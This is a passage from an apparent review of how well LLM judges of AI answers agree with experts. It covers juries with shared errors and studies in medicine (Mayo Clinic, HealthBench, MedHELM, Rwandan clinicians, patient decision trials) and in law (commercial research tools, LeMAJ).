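More recent work on news summaries found the opposite pattern, with judge models agreeing more with experts than with crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. Scores from a Qwen2.5 judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports the same pattern for two newer judges on three of four criteria.

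Human raters, like judge models, can be consistent without measuring the quality that matters. The crowdworkers in Narayanan's study agreed with one another quite well, but their ratings didn't detectably distinguish between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A judge of a news summary has the article in its prompt, but a judge of dietary advice may need professional knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. LLM judges therefore don't always agree with lay people over experts, but agreement with lay raters is poor evidence that a judge can assess specialist advice, so any claim that a judge "agrees with humans" should specify who the raters were.

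### Why a jury keeps shared errors

Developers often replace a single judge with a jury, hoping that errors will cancel out. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of dangerous answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%, the chance that at least two judges miss the same answer, but the jury still misses 10% if all three miss the same answers.

Averaging scores has the same limitation. Each judge's score can be written as

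score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Averaging over more judges reduces the effect of each judge's individual errors but leaves the error they share unchanged. If nine judges all overrate accuracy by half a point, their average score will also be half a point too high.

Kohli measured the problem with nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a faithfulness judge does. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is approximately

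n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6 independent ones.

| Test | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for a jury with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
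| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on a sentence pair in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Many of the pairs were ambiguous to people too, but the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on the easier pairs.

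Kohli's judges are from 2024 and 2025. The three newer models in Hossain and colleagues' study are more accurate, but their errors overlap, so they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models increased the independent information but did not always improve the verdicts. A mixed jury of 11 was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone, although the mixed jury did slightly better on a separate set of safety questions.

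Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two products. If a developer counts each of ten judges' votes as a separate observation, the evidence looks stronger than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, this method produced a significant result that disappeared when they counted each test item only once.

Juries can still reduce errors specific to individual judges, and they often outperform their average member. Selecting judges for each answer can help further. Li, Wang and colleagues trained software to predict which of ten judges would be reliable on a given answer, using features such as its length and complexity. On groundedness, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for the average of all ten judges, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.68 for the selected jury. But the method needs human ratings for training, and the trained software worked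 only partly on new subjects.

### Stronger judges, special training and better prompts

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported way to reduce mistakes about correctness, but a judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at predicting human preferences and second from last on correctness. Replacing the judge can also change which product looks better, as Mohammadi's pilot showed, so developers need to validate the new judge before comparing its scores with the old one's.

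Having the judge reason step by step gives mixed results. In *Judging the Judges*, it was the most effective single change for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama on the deceptive pairs. In Kohli's main test, it lowered the jury's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2% and made the judges' errors more similar. Neither study covers the latest reasoning models, and Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models they tested.

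Special training can add errors as well as remove them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, compared with 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. Medical training does not guarantee a better judge either, since the medically trained model in the German audit detected the fewest serious errors.

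Worked examples helped more than written rules in that audit. Rules can fail even when they describe the bias directly: Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, and all eight decision models still showed position bias. Detailed criteria from experts give a judge knowledge it may lack, but don't make it impartial. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with expert-written criteria for finance, consulting and science, still needed methods to reduce judges' bias towards particular companies' models.

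## Medical advice: agreement with clinicians and results with patients

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) review 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026, compared with 49 in the review described earlier. They conclude that LLM judges often show moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that reliability varies substantially between tasks.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
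|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Each row covers fewer than a tenth of the 134 studies. Researchers whose judge did badly may also be less likely to publish a figure, so the medians could be too favourable.

Judges did best on well-defined tasks. Raw agreement was 0.89 when a judge checked individual statements in hospital records, but 0.73 when it rated mental health counselling. Small changes to a task could greatly affect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

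Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined, so a developer could truthfully quote different figures for the same judge. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

### A judge with approved medical evidence

One of the most favourable results comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied AIVA, an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery on topics such as fasting, medication and recovery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it.

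Two physicians independently sorted every exchange into four categories, and a third helped settle disagreements. AIVA succeeded if it correctly answered a question within its scope or declined one outside it, such as a question about insurance. It failed if it answered a question within its scope badly or engaged with one it should have declined. An LLM judge sorted the same exchanges into the same categories and agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

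For safety, it is more useful to merge the four categories into correct and incorrect:

| | Judge passed | Judge flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge flagged 322 of 357 incorrect answers, a sensitivity of 90%. Its miss rate of 10% was about the same as that of the best judge of patient letters in Pakull and colleagues' German audit. Collaco and colleagues report the 90.2% as specificity and give a sensitivity of 94.6%, because they treat correct answers as the cases the judge has to detect.

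If physicians had read only the 372 flagged exchanges, 29% of the total, they would have found 90% of all the incorrect exchanges. The judge's estimate of AIVA's overall accuracy, 71.1%, was also close to the physicians' 72.2%.

The judge had no reference answers, so this is evidence that a reference-free judge can work in medicine. But it had much more information than an off-the-shelf faithfulness metric. It could use both the passages AIVA had retrieved and a separate collection of approved clinical guidance, which might reveal that AIVA had relied on the wrong passage. Its prompt set out the physicians' rules as a decision tree, with worked examples. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions from physicians, then left it unchanged for the real patients.

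AIVA and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make the same errors. The miss rate already includes any shared errors because it was measured against physicians' verdicts, but the rate could differ for another assistant or hospital. The incorrect category also includes exchanges in which AIVA had no relevant content. A judge can probably recognise those more easily than a plausible but wrong instruction about medication.

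When the judge rejected an answer that the physicians had accepted, it was usually applying a stricter standard. Half of those 50 rejections were for answers that weren't specific enough, for example about timing or technique. Another ten were for generic or overcautious instructions to seek emergency help.

### Eye care: accurate answers and complete answers

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) used 400 questions collected from comments on YouTube videos about eye conditions. Four models answered each question under four prompts, producing 6,400 answers. An ophthalmologist prepared a reference answer to every question. Two judge models compared the models' answers with the reference answers, and a third broke ties.

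To validate this jury, the same ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 of the answers. The researchers included many that the jury had marked as wrong, to ensure the sample contained enough errors for a meaningful test. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Jury and trainee | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
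| Ophthalmologist and trainee | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The jury agreed with the ophthalmologist on accuracy more closely than the trainee did. However, the jury could compare each answer with the ophthalmologist's own, so this result is not evidence for reference-free metrics.

On completeness, the two doctors agreed with each other more than either did with the jury, and the ophthalmologist gave lower marks than the jury on average. The definition of completeness was also narrow. An answer received full marks if it addressed every medical question in the patient's message, even if it left out a warning the patient had not asked about. The 0.44 therefore provides little evidence of whether the jury could find dangerous omissions.

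### HealthBench: criteria for each question

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote marking criteria for each conversation, and an LLM judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criterion requiring a reply to state which medicines to take and at what dose. Each criterion carries points, and those that describe faults deduct them.

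For the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a physician might write three criteria: the reply warns about bleeding, suggests a safer painkiller, and does not call the combination safe. The reply "Yes, it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin" would fail all three, although it would score 1.0 for answer relevancy in DeepEval. The judge would need very little medical knowledge to mark the reply, because the physician has put that knowledge into the criteria.

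HealthBench is therefore not reference-free. Its criteria are in effect a reference answer split into parts that a judge can check one at a time. Grolleau and colleagues' jury also had the advantage of a reference when it looked for facts that physicians had chosen.

This matters when a developer cites HealthBench to defend a different kind of score. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 of the criteria it evaluated. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4.1's F1 score against clinicians as 0.79. F1 combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. In both results the judge already had the physicians' criteria, so they do not show how well it would mark a live question for which nobody has written criteria.

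A good HealthBench score is still better evidence about advice than a good faithfulness score, because physicians decided what the advice should contain. The score also reflects their preferences about style. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that the criteria reward exhaustive and risk-averse replies. Such replies may suit a chatbot that advises patients without supervision, but a clinician might prefer a short answer and a chance to ask follow-up questions.

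### MedHELM: a wide range of tasks and a small validation

MedHELM tests models on 121 medical tasks, which Bedi and colleagues listed with the help of 29 clinicians. They assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the tasks. Twenty-two of the benchmarks have fixed answers. The other 13 require free text, which a jury of three LLMs grades. The jury's rubric covers accuracy, completeness and clarity but, unlike HealthBench's, has no separate criteria for each question.

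Clinicians rated 56 outputs from two of the benchmarks to validate the jury. The table shows the intraclass correlation with the clinicians' ratings for the jury and for two formulas that measure a text's similarity to a reference.

| | Jury | ROUGE-L (shared wording) | BERTScore (similar meaning) | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from consultations (31) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
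| Answers to patients' questions (25) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Combined (56) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The evidence is too weak to support Bedi and colleagues' claim that the combined result establishes the jury's validity "as a stand-in for clinician raters". The 95% interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on each benchmark separately, one of the two simple formulas did better than the jury.

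The researchers also rescaled each rater's scores before comparing them, so marking everything too high would not lower the jury's measured agreement with clinicians. The same was true in Croxford and colleagues' study of summaries. Models scored highest on the benchmark for writing clinical notes and communicating with patients, up to 0.89 out of 1. Bedi and colleagues attribute this to the models' strength in natural language, but a lenient jury could also have contributed.

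### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

Williams and colleagues tested judges without question-specific criteria. Community health workers in Rwanda had submitted questions of the kind they might ask when treating a patient. Local clinicians and five LLMs answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians rated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, possible harm, understanding of the local context and demographic bias. Two of them rated each answer from 1 to 5, and discussed their ratings when they differed by more than a point.

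Five LLM judges rated the same answers, using the same rubric and four examples of human marking. For each criterion, the researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians if its average mark was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Overall marking | Effect of length | Change in error in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 | +0.05 |
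| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Lenient | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Much too harsh | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Much too lenient | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Lenient | 1.98 | −0.13 |

Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. The same answers could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which model a developer chose as the judge.

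For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher mark from Gemini were 3.38 times as great. The clinicians also favoured longer answers, but with an odds ratio of only 1.20. The judges had explicit instructions not to let length affect their marks. Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content, so padding would often not have lowered an answer's mark.

The last column shows how much further a judge's marks were from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's most widely spoken language, than in English. MedGemma's gap changed most, by about a quarter of a point. Gemini's change is uncertain, and GPT-OSS's marks were closer to the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda. A developer who validates a judge in English can't assume that it will mark equally well in another language.

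No judge could assess demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect mark for avoiding it, while the clinicians found some bias. The judges did better on the separate criterion for local context, so this was not a general failure to understand the setting.

Combining the judges helped a little. The best jury was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' marks on those same criteria. A developer without clinicians' marks would have to weight the judges equally, and a jury weighted that way was equivalent on only one criterion.

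Even "equivalent" overstates the agreement, because the test compares average marks, and a judge can have the right average while giving high marks to the wrong answers. When marks were compared answer by answer, the average kappa was 0.22 between an LLM and a clinician, 0.53 between two LLMs, and 0.32 between two clinicians. When the researchers ran the same LLM again, agreement between the runs was 0.90. The LLM judges were highly repeatable and agreed with one another, but they did not agree closely with the clinicians.

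Williams and colleagues point out that LLMs have outperformed clinicians at answering such questions, so when a judge disagrees with clinicians, the judge might sometimes be closer to the truth. That is more plausible for medical consensus than for bias against Rwandan patients, which local clinicians are better placed to recognise.

Cost is the judges' clearest advantage. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12 per answer in either language, while each clinician's rating cost $9.17. Williams and colleagues think LLM juries might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models, but consider it premature to phase out human experts.

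### Finding the incomplete answers

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell which answers are incomplete, which an average mark for omissions doesn't show. They count an answer as incomplete if it leaves out something a patient needs to know to decide safely or get care in time.

One dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer omitted and how much harm the omission could cause, and they rated 34% of the answers incomplete. The other dataset has 1,281 conversations selected from HealthBench. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the medically trained OpenBioLLM 70B) acted as judges, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, or a checklist.

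On MedExpert, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, excluding the checklist. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had chosen answers at random. In the Mayo Clinic study, physicians could have found 90% of the incorrect answers by reading 29% of the exchanges.

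Changing the prompt mostly affected how often the judges flagged answers. Using the three-point scale, Llama flagged 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers. When the prompt included examples and an instruction to look for gaps, it flagged 47%, but its AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.63 because it also flagged more of the complete answers.

Using the five-point scale, GPT-5 Mini flagged 93% of the incomplete MedExpert answers. But only 35% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, almost the same as the share in the whole dataset (34%). A developer could make such a judge look good by reporting only the first figure.

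The HealthBench results are weaker evidence because a model produced the labels. The dataset doesn't include verdicts on completeness, so DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the "ideal" answer supplied with each conversation against the physicians' criteria. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria, and 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete by that standard. GPT-4.1 may have marked too strictly, or the criteria may require more than a good answer needs, as Bedi and colleagues' criticism would suggest. The judges did worse on the MedExpert labels, which came from clinicians.

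Even when a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they often had different reasons:

| Reasons for a shared "incomplete" verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Same main concern | 24.6% |
| Partly the same | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

In one example, an answer discussed lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted it to warn against using weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's suggestion was to explain when to stop exercising and which conditions make lifting unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. That suggestion is reasonable, but a developer who revised the answer to match it would still have left out the warning the clinician wanted. GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons, so the percentages are approximate.

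When the judges passed an answer that the clinicians considered incomplete, their explanations gave no indication that anything was missing in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric. None of the three judges is among the strongest current models, which might do better.

### Why some judges do so much better

The favourable and unfavourable studies used different judges, but that doesn't explain all of the difference in their results, because the same judge can do well on one criterion and badly on another. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which three experts and five LLM judges rated the same 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The table shows how often, on average, the LLM judges chose the experts' median label.

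| Criterion | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

Most answers agreed with the consensus, so a judge could have scored well on the first row by approving everything. The researchers therefore also tested the judges on 35 plausible answers that deliberately contradicted the consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them. Accuracy on missing content varied widely and was only 13% for one judge.

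A judge can look for false statements in the answer itself. Finding omissions first requires working out what the answer should have included, and rating harm requires predicting what a patient might do. Both depend on clinical knowledge that a general rubric doesn't supply.

DeLucia and colleagues' results with checklists support the same conclusion. On MedExpert, where models wrote the checklist for each question, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. On HealthBench, where the judges used the physicians' own criteria, it was 0.85 to 0.93. The researchers set the HealthBench result aside because the labels came from the same criteria, so it isn't evidence of agreement with clinicians. But it does suggest that even quite different models can apply a physician's list in much the same way, though they have more difficulty writing a good list themselves.

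The Mayo Clinic judge had approved guidance and a decision tree, and the ophthalmology jury had reference answers. The judges in the Rwandan study had only a general question about whether an answer omitted critical information, and had to infer what would be critical for a health worker there. Williams and colleagues suggest that a prompt with Rwandan guidelines and more examples might narrow the gap.

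Explicit criteria do not fully explain the differences in agreement. The Mayo Clinic researchers refined their prompt for one assistant, while Williams and colleagues deliberately tested judges without refinement. A verdict of correct or incorrect is also easier to match than a mark from 1 to 5. The ophthalmology study defined completeness quite explicitly, but agreement was still only moderate.

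### What members of the public do with the advice

Even perfect agreement between judges and clinicians would show only that an answer is good. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people using LLMs make good decisions. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms, choose one of five levels of care from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

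The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which another LLM played the patient.

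| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| LLM playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used their normal methods as for LLM users. The two groups did not detectably differ in how often they chose the right level of care. On average, then, access to a model that could identify the condition 95% of the time did not help people, and it may have made them worse at recognising what was wrong.

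Part of the problem was that people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their performance when given the full scenario.

People also had trouble using the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

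Reference-free metrics would miss much of this. If someone leaves out an important symptom, a reply can be relevant to the question as typed and still be wrong for the person. In one case, two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Both replies address the question, so they could get similar scores for answer relevancy.

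Retrieval didn't solve the problem either. Users of Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers, named the fewest relevant conditions of any group.

Two tests without real users also failed to predict users' results. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The LLM playing the patient did better than real people, and its success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to theirs. A developer therefore can't assume that simulated conversations will show how patients use a product.

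The study tested models from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, although Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether progress on benchmarks will help real users. Participants imagined their symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe theirs more carefully or, if stressed, less carefully.

### Users with medical training

Medical knowledge may help people get more from a model. The randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* had 68 participants, half of whom could use an LLM. Those with the LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others (adjusted odds ratio 7.0, 95% interval 3.8 to 14.4). In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got the diagnosis right, and none of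 the others did.

Medical students know more than the public about which findings matter, and may be better at recognising a sensible diagnosis. The students' cases also left more room for improvement, since students without an LLM rarely solved them. Bean and colleagues, by contrast, chose common conditions that people could look up.

But professional training doesn't guarantee a benefit from AI assistance. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with an LLM did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone. In another study, AI assistance didn't improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, although the AI alone outperformed them.

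The two randomised trials used written cases, so neither measured an effect on anyone's health. The Mayo Clinic study involved real patients, but the physicians rated what AIVA wrote, not what the patients did next. Those ratings don't establish how the patients fared, because a patient might ignore a wrong instruction about fasting or misunderstand a correct one.

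## Legal and financial advice: scores compared with expert findings

Researchers have compared LLM judges with lawyers and financial advisers far less often than with clinicians. The experts' findings in both fields show especially clearly that faithfulness scores can be high even when an answer relies on the wrong passage. The passage may support every word of the answer, but a court has overruled it, another jurisdiction's law applies, or the product it describes does not suit the client.

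### Why a supporting passage is not enough in law

A judgment stays in the database after a later court overrules it, so an AI legal assistant can accurately summarise a rule that no longer applies. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues found this and related errors in commercial legal research tools. The last column of the table gives the likely result of an accurate faithfulness check.

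| Error | Example | Would faithfulness catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The authority is no longer good law | Lexis+ AI described a rule allowing police to search a car for a driver's identity documents, and cited the case that overturned the rule | Not if the retrieved passage only describes the old rule |
| The authority does not apply | Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about tax court deadlines | No, because the case supports what the answer says about it |
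| The authority does not say what the answer claims | Westlaw's tool said a court had recognised players' rights to content they made in a video game, but the court was only describing the defendant's announcement | Yes, if the judge reads the passage correctly |

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it follows the documents supplied, even if they are irrelevant or wrong. Magesh and colleagues also require the cited documents to govern the legal question.

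### What lawyers found in commercial research tools

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions about US law and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not select questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4 between March and May 2024.

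People with legal expertise then coded every answer by hand, first as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then coded each correct answer as grounded, misgrounded (it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply) or ungrounded (it cites nothing for its key claims). An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and grounded, hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. Another coder independently labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them, a kappa of 0.77.

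| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43% of questions. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column, but mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. The coding was also lenient, since an answer that addressed only part of the question still counted as correct.

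The researchers traced the likely causes of hallucinations, of which an answer could have several, by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and an inapplicable authority to 38%. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the retrieved text, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. A faithfulness check is best suited to catching such faulty reasoning, so it would probably be more useful for Westlaw's tool than for Lexis+ AI.

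Magesh and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same headline rates, but those rates are now of historical interest. LexisNexis had released a second version of its product by the time the preprint came out.

### Newer results on legal tools

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing which product it came from.

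Average accuracy was 78% to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT, which could search the web. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their cited sources. Across all participants, scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, but only 14 questions did.

The accuracy figures are averages of scores that allow partial credit, so they do not show what share of responses contain errors. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) misreads them as showing that about one response in five does. The figures also do not show how much the products in the 2024 study have improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in the evaluation that produced them. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have made the published results more favourable.

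Vals AI, which sells AI evaluation, did not use automated scoring for its legal research report, on the grounds that the correctness of responses to legal research questions can vary so much. It had used an automated evaluation framework for its first legal report eight months earlier, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

Other studies that LLRX reviews show that the accuracy of a model's legal answers can vary with date and place. On a law exam, OpenAI's o3 model applied the Chevron doctrine, a rule about when courts defer to government agencies, even though the Supreme Court had already overruled it. When researchers asked three 2024 models about the same legal scenarios in different cities, the hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. A developer who validates a legal assistant on US questions therefore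 can't assume the result holds elsewhere.

LLRX also describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students with a RAG-based legal tool produced about as many hallucinations as those with no AI. Students with o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial is weak evidence about clients without legal training, who would be less able to check an answer.

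### LLM judges compared with lawyers

The most direct test of the common metrics is in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025). The researchers, from Amazon and the legal AI company Robin AI, interviewed four lawyers about how they review an answer and built an LLM judge that imitates them. It splits an answer into points, labels each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then adds any important points that are missing. Like the faithfulness metric, it needs no reference answer, because it checks answers against the contract.

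The researchers compared this judge and several DeepEval metrics with lawyers' ratings of answers about contracts. One set of questions came from Robin AI's own collection of about 1,000, and the other came from LegalBench, a public benchmark. The table gives the correlation of the judge and each metric with the lawyers' ratings.

| Lawyers' criterion | Metric | Robin AI contracts | LegalBench contracts |
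|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, including omissions | DeepEval answer relevancy | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| | DeepEval faithfulness | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| | LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Correctness | DeepEval judge with a custom prompt | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| | LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The DeepEval relevance scores had almost no relationship with the lawyers' ratings. Both metrics gave nearly every answer close to full marks. On LegalBench, their scores still matched the lawyers' ratings 41% to 45% of the time, because the lawyers rated about half the answers fully relevant.

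Enguehard and colleagues compared faithfulness with ratings of relevance instead of correctness, so theirs is a somewhat unfair test of faithfulness. But a buyer who sees a high faithfulness score for a contract assistant may well assume that lawyers would approve of its answers, and in this test the score did not predict their approval. Sha and colleagues reported faithfulness above 0.95 for the legal assistant they tested, but no lawyers reviewed it, so their evidence also doesn't show whether lawyers would approve of its answers.

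The lawyers' detailed labels help explain the result. In one set, they labelled 1,287 points that the answers made and found only 24 incorrect, which is the kind of error faithfulness is designed to detect. They also listed 857 points that the answers should have included but did not, and faithfulness cannot detect these omissions.

LeMAJ's results are modest apart from the 0.70. More than 90% of LegalBench answers were fully correct, so the researchers added 20 that they had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong. Such errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. The most common fault in the judge's labels was leniency about the level of detail. The researchers also trained a smaller judge on lawyers' labels. It reached 82% accuracy without marking any point as incorrect, much like the judge in the earlier example that passed every answer.

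The lawyers agreed with each other more on correctness than on relevance. Two lawyers gave the same correctness rating to 77% of LegalBench answers, and to 88% when they rated the answers point by point. For relevance, the figures were 53% and 54%. These rates are not corrected for chance agreement. Some of the judge's weakness on relevance may reflect disagreement among lawyers about what a good legal answer should include.

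An LLM judge can still score inaccurately when it is given the correct answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) used the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o marked exam papers written by LLMs, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and scored every paper higher than the examining committee did. Its scores for style and language were close to the committee's, but its scores for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument were far too high. *No Free Labels* found that references helped judges a great deal, but a long legal argument is harder to compare with a reference than a figure in an accounting problem.

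The published comparison of DeepEval's standard scores with lawyers' ratings covers only questions about contracts, where the governing document is already in the prompt. High scores on these questions would not show that a system can find the right authority, which open legal research also requires. This limitation remains even though GPT-4o and the Claude 3.5 judge in LeMAJ are old models and GPT-5.2 was 99% accurate on Legal RAG Bench.

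### The wrong factory's permit

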